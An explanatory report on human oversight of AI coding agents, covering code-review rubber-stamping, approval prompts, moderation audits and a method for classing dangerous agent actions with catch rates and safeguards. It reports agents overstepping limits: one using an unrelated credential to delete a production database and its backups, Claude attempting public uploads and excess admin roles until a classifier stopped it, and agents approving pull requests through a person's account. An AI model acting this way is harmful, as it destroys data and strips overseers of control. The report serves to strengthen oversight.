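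Before accusing the reviewer, the manager should find out what happened outside those 40 seconds:

- The reviewer may have approved the same code earlier. At Manji's company, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals over less than three weeks because the code had changed afterwards. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought in updates from the main version. One engineer said that approving an unchanged change again took "close to zero effort", which is reasonable.
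- The reviewer may have watched the agent write the code, or read a draft before the author opened the pull request.
- Most of the 600 lines may be files that a program generated, such as a list of installed packages.
- Another AI system may have read the lines. Anthropic advises teams to let Claude check every pull request, while engineers judge its intent and risk.
- An agent may have submitted the approval through the reviewer's account.

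If none of these applies, the reviewer did not examine the code. They may still have looked at the title and the list of files, and might have refused a change to the wrong project. The approval was therefore a rubber stamp for bugs but perhaps not for glaring mistakes, whether or not the code later turned out to be fine. An employer needs to say whether an approval is supposed to rule out bugs or only glaring mistakes.

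A single fast approval could have an innocent explanation that nobody remembers. A stronger test is to compare how long the reviewer spends on small and large changes of a similar kind. A reviewer who spends as long on six lines as on 600 is probably not reading either change.

### When reviewers do read the code

Two experiments by Larissa Braz and colleagues at the University of Zurich show that reviewers can miss security flaws in code they have spent time reviewing. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. The instructions didn't mention security. For 80 of the reviewers, the code was open to SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types a database command into a form. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number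 that gave the user an unfair benefit. Both flaws arose because the program didn't check what users typed.

Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers given code with an SQL injection flaw (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 given code with a negative-number flaw (21%) did. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL flaw and seven found the negative-number flaw, leaving 60 who never found the flaw in their code.

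Some of those who found the vulnerability on the second look said they had been checking for good programming practice the first time. Eight people mistook the vulnerability for an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted. Those eight were certainly not rubber-stamping, but they would appear in the record as having missed the flaw, just like the others who missed it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested instructions and checklists with 150 people. This time, a 160-line change contained both flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

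| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The researchers say that people told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12% without the instruction to 54% with the instruction alone. That is still a large effect for an instruction of one sentence and a definition. Adding a checklist brought no statistically significant improvement, although each checklist had items pointing to both flaws.

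Only one person found the logged passwords without being told to look for security problems, and that person worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about this mistake. Three people who missed the other flaw said finding it wasn't their responsibility. An employer can fix both the lack of awareness and the lack of responsibility by telling reviewers what to look for. But the improvement may fade, because these volunteers were reviewing one change that was faulty, while someone told to look for security problems in every pull request will usually find none.

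### How people review agents' pull requests

Recent studies disagree about whether people neglect agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests from late 2024 to July 2025 had no review, and that only AI had reviewed 59% of the rest. But a comparison of agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects found that similar shares, 30% and 31%, had at least one human reviewer. Of the human comments on agents' work, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a test, compared with 2% of those on people's work.

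Other studies measured different things. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) looked at authors with no special rights over a project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) counted third-party approvals. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, counted very fast merges with no recorded review or comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separated pull requests that people made with AI from those they made alone.

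| Source | What it counted | Agent or AI-assisted | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Had a human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* | Had an outside review | 64% | 83% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Had a third party's approval | 35% | 53% |
| Russo | Merged within two minutes without review or comment | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged without outside review or comment | 79% | 20% |

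The fast merges may have explanations other than rubber-stamping, though they look like the best evidence of it. In the wider data that Russo used, developers or their software merged 57.7% of successful agent pull requests within six minutes of opening. Many agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have checked the code beforehand. People who can merge their own work may also have used agents more. In the projects Russo compared, owners or members launched 44% of the agents' pull requests and wrote 28% of the human ones.

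Third-party approvals suggest otherwise, because reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's. Once a third party had approved a change, projects merged 95% of the agents' changes and 96% of the people's. The agent Devin once proposed deleting two lines from the project crewAI. An automated review followed within two minutes, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved it in seven minutes, which was plenty of time to check the deletion. If reviewers had been approving whatever agents sent them, Devin's version should have gone through.

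Some evidence suggests that reviewers put extra effort into AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code was worse.

Reviewers may also approve more and comment less as they gain experience with agents' pull requests. Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

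Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, meaning that reviewers stopped looking closely after seeing a run of good code. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, since they had no measure of code quality. But they argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more changes while inspecting them just as thoroughly. This argument is inconclusive because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, so they could leave fewer comments without inspecting less closely. Even at the end, most reviews did not approve the change.

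*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same reviewers, tested whether their comments became more careless. The comments' vocabulary, references to code and requests for action showed no steady decline. An AI classifier that used the comments' meaning to tell early ones from late ones scored 0.74 on a standard measure, compared with 0.71 for always answering "late". A manager is therefore unlikely to catch a tiring reviewer by analysing the language of their comments.

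Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. More changes could get a human reviewer while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy, so this trend is compatible with habituation and with the findings of Yu and colleagues, although Agarwal and colleagues present it as a disagreement with them. Whether agents' work received more or less independent review than people's depended on whether the developer who launched the agent counted as an independent reviewer. An employer should decide whether to count that developer before calculating any review rate.

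### When the record can't show who decided

All these measures assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. Manji, the technical lead of the London company, found that this was no longer true there. From 3 October 2026, the company required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main version. In the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes, excluding routine bot updates, and all met the requirement. But 71 (27%) had been approved only by an AI agent using Manji's account.

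Manji had set up the work so that one agent reviewed an engineer's pull request and submitted the approval, usually through a script that first checked whether the automatic tests had passed. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. Some of the 71 approvals may therefore not have been rubber stamps, but nobody can show that a person decided any particular one. Forty-three of the changes had already reached the live product.

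Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. A company that doesn't do this can't tell which approvals came from its people, so it can't measure whether they are rubber-stamping and will struggle to discipline anyone for a bad approval.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions closely. In a survey that Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, but 64 of them (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review.

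The 61% figure counts careful code reviewers who often skipped close review of at least one of the survey's seven types of action, so it doesn't mean that most of them approved everything. Across all respondents, the share who often skipped close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Less careful code reviewers were about as likely as careful ones to often skip close review of at least one type, but this comparison is imprecise. The data are consistent with careful reviewers being anywhere from much less likely to slightly more likely to do so.

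Whether developers inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, was a better guide to how closely they reviewed agents' actions than their general carefulness. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to skip close review of four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

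These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative. Someone who considers an approval routine may also not remember it as careless. Logs would be better evidence, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Managers of the other 80% may be unable to calculate any of the four measures for approval prompts.

### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software or another user has flagged them. Their work is more like an approval queue than code review is, because each decision takes seconds. *The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 report for The Verge, describes a moderator at a Facebook contractor's office in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. The moderator had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation if the daily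 total fell into the 200s.

The office checked quality by having a second employee review 50 or 60 of roughly 1,500 decisions a week, with a target of 95% accuracy. The moderator complained to Newton that this measured only agreement, since a decision counted as correct if both people wrongly allowed a post selling drugs. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten.

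A weekly sample that small also gives a noisy measure of one person's accuracy. If a moderator is right 95% of the time and an auditor checks 55 decisions, the moderator will score 91% or lower about one week in seven by chance. The method works even worse for approval prompts. If 2% of an agent's actions are dangerous, a random sample of 55 will contain about one of them on average, so an overseer who approved everything would usually pass. Auditors should oversample high-risk actions.

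Auditing reviewers by whether others agree with them works best when the right answer is clear, and for speech it often isn't. In 2017, Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, with about ten people judging each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained moderators, who have detailed rules, would probably agree more. Two engineers should find it easier to agree on whether a command deletes a live database, so audits of agent oversight could be more reliable than audits of moderation.

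Moderators' records also depend on what the software shows them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) explains that automated moderation can remove harmless posts and leave hateful ones up. A person who reviews only flagged posts can correct the first kind of error but never sees the second. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but these don't provide an independent check on moderators' overrides if the platform calculates them from those same overrides.

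How often moderators follow a wrong flag is harder to estimate, because few if any published experiments have given working moderators flags the researchers knew to be false. The best evidence comes from other kinds of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, researchers found weaker bias or none.

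The survey suggests that people in the first group had no incentive to check the machine's advice. That is plausible, but the experts also knew more, so these studies can't separate the effects of knowledge and motivation. Moderators fall somewhere between the two groups, since they are trained and care about their scores but have only seconds to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which is another reason not to use a single figure for moderators or for overseers of agents.

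### Three causes that need different remedies

Rubber-stamping can result from too little time, too little information or a lack of consequences. A manager who addresses the wrong cause will waste effort. Requiring an overseer to spend at least 60 seconds on each prompt, for instance, doesn't help if the overseer can't see what the script does.

Lack of time is the easiest to recognise, because the manager can multiply the number of items by a realistic reading time and compare the total with the length of the shift. Reading 400 prompts at 30 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes, before the overseer investigates anything. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Salesforce describes the same problem among its engineers and says that faults got through because of the workflow, "not because of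 negligence". The remedy is to send people fewer or smaller items, or to add reviewers, because telling the existing reviewers to be more careful doesn't give them more time.

More time doesn't help reviewers who lack the information they need to spot a fault. This was true of players of the browser game who saw only `npm run analyze` in the prompt, although the script was in the log above. The people in Braz's experiments had all the code in front of them and no deadline, but many didn't know that security was part of the task, and some didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. They needed instructions and training. An overseer whose screen hides what a command does needs a screen that shows it.

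The third cause, poor motivation, is harder to see in a log. Refusing an action delays the work and may annoy a colleague, while a wrong approval often has no consequences for the person who gave it. One sign of poor motivation is that reviewers rarely find a fault the first time but can find it when asked to look again. Of the 28 people who initially missed the SQL flaw, 13 found it when asked to look again, though a change of focus explains this better than indifference. A manager could distinguish between these explanations by telling reviewers exactly what to look for. If they still miss faults they have the time and knowledge to find, poor motivation becomes the more likely cause.

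Punishing wrong approvals more heavily may teach reviewers to refuse everything doubtful. It is safer to begin by showing reviewers what happened after their decisions, and by protecting those who refuse in good faith even when the action turns out to be safe. The review system also has to enforce refusals and conditions. At Manji's company, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a possibly wrong figure before merging. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account with the figure unfixed.

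## Writing down which dangerous states an overseer must notice

A manager can't tell a careless approval from a reasonable one without knowing what the approval was supposed to catch. A deployer can settle this beforehand by listing the dangerous states that matter and deciding what to expect of the overseer in each. A dangerous state is a situation in which the agent has done, or is about to do, something that will cause serious harm unless someone intervenes. The work has six steps:

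1. List the dangerous states for one deployment.
2. For each state, name the cue, where it appears and how long it is visible before the harm.
3. Choose the kind of person whose abilities set the standard.
4. Put each state in one of four classes: the overseer must notice it unaided, must notice it once flagged, must ask a question, or cannot fairly be expected to notice it.
5. Set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.
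6. Give every state in the last class a technical safeguard and a named owner.

Most of the questions come from two frameworks. The four questions in "should have noticed" are based on preconditions from Gaube and colleagues, who break the first one down into whether cues are accessible, observable and timely. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, names four components of oversight: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, observation of its actions, control over what it may do, and timely intervention. The frameworks overlap heavily, but Passi and Singh's "control" includes limits that people set before the agent starts. A deployer has to rely on those limits when no overseer could notice the danger. Neither framework sorts dangers into classes or sets catch rates, so those steps go beyond both.

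Suppose a company that sells booking software to gyms gives a coding agent access to its production database, which holds customer data. An engineer answers the agent's approval prompts between other tasks. Each prompt shows the exact command and the agent's one-line reason for it, below a scrolling log.

### Listing the states

The gym company can start its list of dangerous states with incidents at other companies. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to the cloud provider. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a task in a staging (rehearsal) environment. When its credentials didn't work, it used an access token from an unrelated file. The gym company can list two states from this case: using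 a credential from an unrelated file, and deleting storage along with its backups.

Anthropic describes two more cases from its own offices, both stopped by its classifier. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

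A list that covers only past incidents will miss dangerous states that haven't yet caused harm. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) audited a company's marketing agent over four weeks. The agent's outcomes rarely broke policy (8%), but the audit's measure of unresolved risk was 61%. A typical hidden problem was an email draft containing internal prices that was about to go to an outside platform.

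Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, offer a way to find such states before they cause harm. They name six factors that make an action riskier:

- how harmful its direct output is
- how many people or things it touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it

A deployer can identify dangerous states by taking an ordinary action and changing one factor at a time. For example, correcting one customer's record is routine, but applying the same correction to every customer would be a disaster.

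Entries should be narrow. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23.4% of practitioners said they would never let an agent delete anything. Most would sometimes allow it, so an entry that just says "deletion" is too broad. Anthropic's scale of harm can help set the cut-off for which states to list. It runs from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The gym company lists eight states that it would rate at about 7 or higher.

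### Naming the cue and timing it

| Dangerous state | Cue | Where it appears | How long before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live table | A delete command that names the table and the live server | The prompt | Until the engineer answers |
| Changing every customer's record instead of one | No condition limiting which rows change | The prompt | Until the engineer answers |
| Sending a secret outside | A database password in a report bound for a public site | Inside the file, which the prompt names but doesn't show | Until the engineer answers |
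| Granting excess privileges | An administrator role for a read-only task | The role is in the prompt, the task at the start of the session | Until the engineer answers |
| Using a credential from an unrelated file | The file's location | The prompt | Until the engineer answers |
| Resetting the live database instead of the test copy | A changed address in a settings file | One line of the log, 40 minutes earlier | About three seconds |
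| Deleting storage that also holds the backups | The provider's rule that backups go too | The provider's documentation | Never on screen |
| Introducing a subtle logic error | Refunds that are a few cents wrong | A test that nobody has run | Never on screen |

Gaube and colleagues' three adjectives work well as separate checks on this table. The provider's rule about backups is accessible, since anyone can look it up, but it isn't observable to someone answering a prompt. The changed address was observable for three seconds, long before it mattered. Gaube and colleagues also warn about cues fragmented across systems. The cue for excess privileges has a milder version of this problem, because the engineer has to compare a role in the prompt with a request made an hour earlier.

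The last column should measure the time until the harm becomes hard to reverse. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a warning that appeared after it started would have been almost useless. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that another agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady pace, stopping it after 20 seconds would have limited the loss to about 9,300 files. It is harder to say whether an overseer could have noticed the danger in that case. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A command that names only the folder containing the link doesn't show that files elsewhere are at risk.

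### Choosing the comparison person

A cue that is obvious to a database specialist can be meaningless to a gym owner. The deployer therefore has to say whether the standard is based on the abilities of an ordinary user, a trained overseer or a domain expert. In each case, it should imagine a reasonable person of that kind, who reads what is on the screen, rather than an average one.

The standard should be an ordinary user when anyone can sign up for the agent, since these users have no training. They can still catch a good deal. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The paper's figures imply that people who had to decide on each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven.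 But these participants had nothing else to do, and they should have blocked more than a third of all the actions they saw.

A trained overseer suits a company that employs people mainly to review agents. The deployer chooses what the training covers, so it can raise the standard when it learns of a new danger. But someone who knows how agents fail may not know which database table the business depends on.

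A domain expert can interpret cues that other people can't. Passi and Singh describe a scientist checking an agent's analysis of how fruit flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on a plot should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But experts are expensive, and technical skill did not help people notice a compromised agent in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

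The choice of overseer also affects what the screen should show. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert doing high-stakes work probably needs detailed records of the agent's actions, while a novice may need automated alerts and simple summaries.

A sensible rule is to choose the least expert person who will be on duty. If a specialist covers weekdays and a junior developer covers nights, the standard has to suit the junior developer, or the company has to change the rota. The gym company chooses an engineer who reads database commands fluently and has had an hour's training on this agent, but is not a security specialist.

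### Sorting the states into four classes

Each class describes a different duty:

- Must notice unaided: the cue is on the screen, and the comparison person would recognise the danger on reading it.
- Must notice once flagged: the person couldn't be expected to find the cue, but would understand it if the software pointed it out. The duty starts with the flag, much as a Level 3 driver's starts with a request to intervene or an evident failure.
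- Must ask: the person can't tell whether the action is dangerous, but can tell that something doesn't fit. They must hold the action until they have checked.
- Cannot fairly be expected to notice: the cue is missing, too brief, too late or beyond the person's understanding, or the person has no way to stop the action.

The gym company's engineer must notice a command that deletes a live table or changes every customer's record, because the engineer can read the command and see what it does. The prompt shows the name of a file the agent is sending, but nobody can open every file, so the engineer must notice a password inside one only once a scanner reports it.

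Excess privileges belong under "must ask" because the engineer knows that the task needed only read access, even though they may not know everything a cloud provider's role permits. The credential from an unrelated file belongs there too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees already responds to deletion requests by asking "why do you want to delete this?" The engineer should ask a colleague or check the provider's records rather than rely on the agent's answer.

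The company can't fairly expect the engineer to notice the other three. Even a careful person may miss the logic error, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left most silent defects unfixed even though they could run tests. Passi and Singh give an example of such an error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, yet the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. Someone with an afternoon to review the finished code might have a duty to test the refunds, so the company would need a separate list for that job.

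### How a new screen changes the class

The engineer can't be expected to notice that `npm run reset-test-data` will reset the live database. Engineers approve this command several times a day, and it normally clears the test copy. The script takes the database's address from a settings file, and 40 minutes ago the agent changed that address to the live database's, but the command on the screen is the same in both cases.

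Suppose the company adds a line to the prompt: "This will erase: LIVE database, 48,210 customers." The engineer, the command and the danger are unchanged, but the state now belongs under "must notice unaided". The software has to get this information from the database itself, because the agent may be wrong about which database it is connected to. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

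Cong and colleagues measured how much this kind of information matters, using AI checkers instead of people. They built 100 pairs of agent tasks that ended in the same action, which broke company policy in one task and was harmless in the other. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. When it was also given the earlier steps and facts such as missing approvals, it caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless actions. Switching models barely helped, since the four others they tried caught between 7% and 13% from the action alone. People need the extra information too, though they might use it less well than the checker did.

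A redesign can also make a dangerous state harder to notice. If the company replaced commands with friendly summaries such as "tidy up old data", the engineer could no longer be expected to notice the deletion of a live table. The company should therefore review its list whenever the screen changes.

### When competent reviewers disagree

A deployer can't put a state under "must notice" just because its own security team finds the danger obvious. If competent people disagree about whether an action is dangerous even after considering it calmly and with plenty of time, some of them would have approved it, so the standard can't require an overseer to reject it in a few seconds.

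Research on AI safety tests can provide a method for checking agreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the same outputs from phone-operating agents without seeing each other's judgments or the reference answers. Both could mark a case as ambiguous. The researchers deliberately included borderline cases and calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes. This order matters because people nearly always agree once they've been told the answer.

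Suppose two of the gym company's engineers independently label 40 actions, some dangerous and some safe. Both call the same 8 dangerous and the same 26 safe, and they split on the other 6, three each way. They agree on 34 of 40, or 85%. But each called 11 of the 40 dangerous, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

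κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

The engineers' score of 0.62 suggests that they don't yet share a standard. Perfect agreement would score 1, and Cong and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.90 when they labelled full records of agents' work.

Kappa measures agreement across the whole set of actions, so to classify a single state, the company needs to show it to more people and count their answers. It could ask ten engineers who match the comparison person, and require the overseer to notice the danger only if at least nine call the action dangerous, though ten people give only a rough estimate. It should ask each engineer both "Is this dangerous?" and "Would you check something before approving it?" Perhaps six of the ten call the administrator role dangerous, while the other four point out that several of the company's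 tools already have it. If all ten would still check something before approving it, the right class is "must ask".

The engineers should first see only what the overseer's screen shows, and then the full record. If they agree only after seeing the full record, the screen leaves out information the overseer needs. The reset of the live database would be such a case. If they still disagree, the cause may be a question of fact, such as what a command does, or of policy, such as whether agents may ever have administrator roles. The company can settle the first by running the command on a copy of the database and the second by making a rule.

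A clear rule probably makes it much easier for people to agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators judged 216 agent runs against a written safety criterion for each case and disagreed on only six. Both annotators worked on the project, and nobody repeated the exercise without the criteria, so it isn't certain how much they helped.

People also seem to agree more about risk than about quality. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) scored the riskiness of an agent's actions and its helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical 91.5% of the time for risk but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the figure for risk only to 91.7%, so when annotators disagreed about risk, they usually disagreed by two points or more. The company should examine each disagreement closely instead of averaging the scores. The 91.5% figure may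 make the annotators look more reliable than they are if most of the actions were plainly harmless.

Agreement among engineers limits what a deployer can demand of an overseer, but it doesn't prove that an action is safe. Ten engineers can all miss the same danger, as the tug companies did when they overlooked the need for radios. If the deployer learns of a danger that its engineers don't recognise, it should treat the state as one nobody can yet be expected to notice, train the engineers to recognise it, and then ask them again.

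### Setting the two rates

The company should set the minimum catch rate by how much loss it can bear. If the agent tries to delete a live table about twice a year and the company will accept one such loss in ten years, it needs to stop 95% of attempts. An engineer who answers prompts between other tasks probably won't catch that many, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. The company might require 80% from the engineer and keep deleted tables recoverable for a day. The engineer would then miss about four deletions in ten years, and the company would meet its target if it recovered three of them.

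If tests show that the engineers catch only 40%, the company has to give them fewer prompts, a better screen or more time, or rely more on the safeguard. It shouldn't leave the written figure at 80% and then blame whoever is on duty when a table is lost.

What counts as a catch depends on the class. Under "must ask", the engineer succeeds by holding the action and checking, even if the check gives the wrong answer. For flagged states, the company should judge the engineer only on actions that the software flagged. If a scanner finds 90% of passwords and the engineer stops 95% of the actions it flags, together they stop 85.5%, but the engineer isn't responsible for the 10% that the scanner missed.

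A false alarm usually can't be assigned to any one dangerous state, so the company should set a maximum false-alarm rate for the whole stream of prompts. If the engineer sees 200 safe prompts a day and each needless refusal wastes ten minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% wastes 20 minutes a day and a rate of 5% wastes an hour and 40 minutes. The company allows 1%. It allows needless questions on another 3%, because a question takes less time than a refusal. Flagged prompts are rarer and more suspicious, so the company lets the engineer refuse up to 20% of those that turn out to be safe.

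### Giving the rest to a safeguard and an owner

The new prompt won't be ready for a month, so for now the company's list looks like this:

| Dangerous state | What the engineer must do | Minimum catch rate | Safeguard and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live table | Notice unaided | 80% | One-day recovery; head of infrastructure |
| Changing every customer's record | Notice unaided | 80% | One-day recovery; head of infrastructure |
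| Sending a secret outside | Notice once flagged | 95% of flagged actions | Password scanner; security lead |
| Granting excess privileges | Ask | 75% | None required |
| Using an unrelated credential | Ask | 75% | None required |
| Resetting the live database | Nothing | None | Separate login that test scripts can't use; platform lead |
| Deleting storage and backups | Nothing | None | Copies with a second provider, out of the agent's reach; head of infrastructure |
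| Subtle error in refunds | Nothing | None | Nightly comparison of refunds with payments; payments lead |

Only the last three states must have a safeguard, but the company has added one for some of the others because it doesn't expect the engineer to catch everything. The safeguard has to work even if every person involved approves the action. Backups don't protect against the deletion of a database if they are deleted along with it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider's system wiped PocketOS's backups after the main database was deleted.

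An extra approval prompt doesn't count as a technical safeguard. One group in Yan's study could set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, 148 actions the user had never requested went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them.

The real list should name a person for each safeguard, not just a job title. When Gaube and colleagues tested their template for documenting oversight, using a hiring system as the case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The person named also needs some authority. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials and inspect its records. The head of infrastructure should restore a backup every few months to check that it works. Until a safeguard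 exists, the agent shouldn't have the access that makes the dangerous state possible.

### Does a list narrow attention?

A list of dangers can help an overseer check for problems quickly, but the overseer may stop looking for dangers that aren't on it. Passi and Singh write that the plot in their fruit fly example "narrowed attention" to a few visual signs. This helped the scientist see quickly whether the analysis still matched a walking fly, but the one-frame error could leave all of those signs looking normal.

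An overseer's attention is narrow even without a list. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the main things they wanted was a clear understanding of their tasks and responsibilities. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, programmers who were told to look for security problems found far more flaws than those who weren't, although every flaw was a security problem. None of the experiments on people supervising agents gave only one of two groups a list and tested both on dangers that weren't on it, so we don't know how much a list would reduce an overseer's ability to notice other dangers.

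A deployer can limit the damage a list of dangerous states does by keeping the overseer's version short and requiring overseers to ask about anything that doesn't fit the task. Salerno and colleagues found that 63.6% of practitioners already look harder at unexpected requests, so this requirement builds on an existing habit. The deployer can also include a few unlisted dangers whenever it tests its overseers. If they catch far fewer of those than people who have never seen the list, the list is causing them to miss dangers it leaves out.

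### Does a list help deployers shift blame?

A cynical deployer could write "must notice unaided" beside every danger and hold the overseer to it after an accident. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can become scapegoats.

This is harder to do if the procedure requires the deployer to show its evidence. Each "must notice" entry should come with a screenshot, the reviewers' votes and overseers' catch rate in tests. Overseers should help write the list and be able to challenge entries. The deployer should also date every version, so that nobody can add a duty after an accident. An overseer accused of missing the deletion of the backups could then point to a document in which the employer had agreed that nobody could be expected to notice it and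 had made the head of infrastructure responsible.

That protection gives companies a reason not to write the list. An entry marked "cannot fairly be expected to notice" shows that the company knew about the danger, which would hurt the company in court if the safeguard turned out not to exist. Some lawyers will probably advise leaving such entries out. Overseers, insurers and customers have the opposite interest, and could ask to see the list before relying on the oversight it describes. An overseer with little bargaining power may still have to accept an unfair list, but a court would not have to follow it.

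## Choosing which actions to put before a person

The gym company wants its engineer to stop 80% of attempts to delete a live table, but the engineer also answers about 200 safe prompts a day. The obvious way to help is to send fewer prompts, but the company then has to decide which actions can go ahead without a person reviewing them, and what will protect it when one of those actions turns out to be dangerous.

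### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively and look harder at plans. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design, and they have no such preference about a command that lists files. Nobody has published how many of the prompts or plans should have been rejected, so neither figure measures how many dangers users caught.

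An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, so the share of prompts that users refuse has more than halved since then. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that people want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives it. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off.

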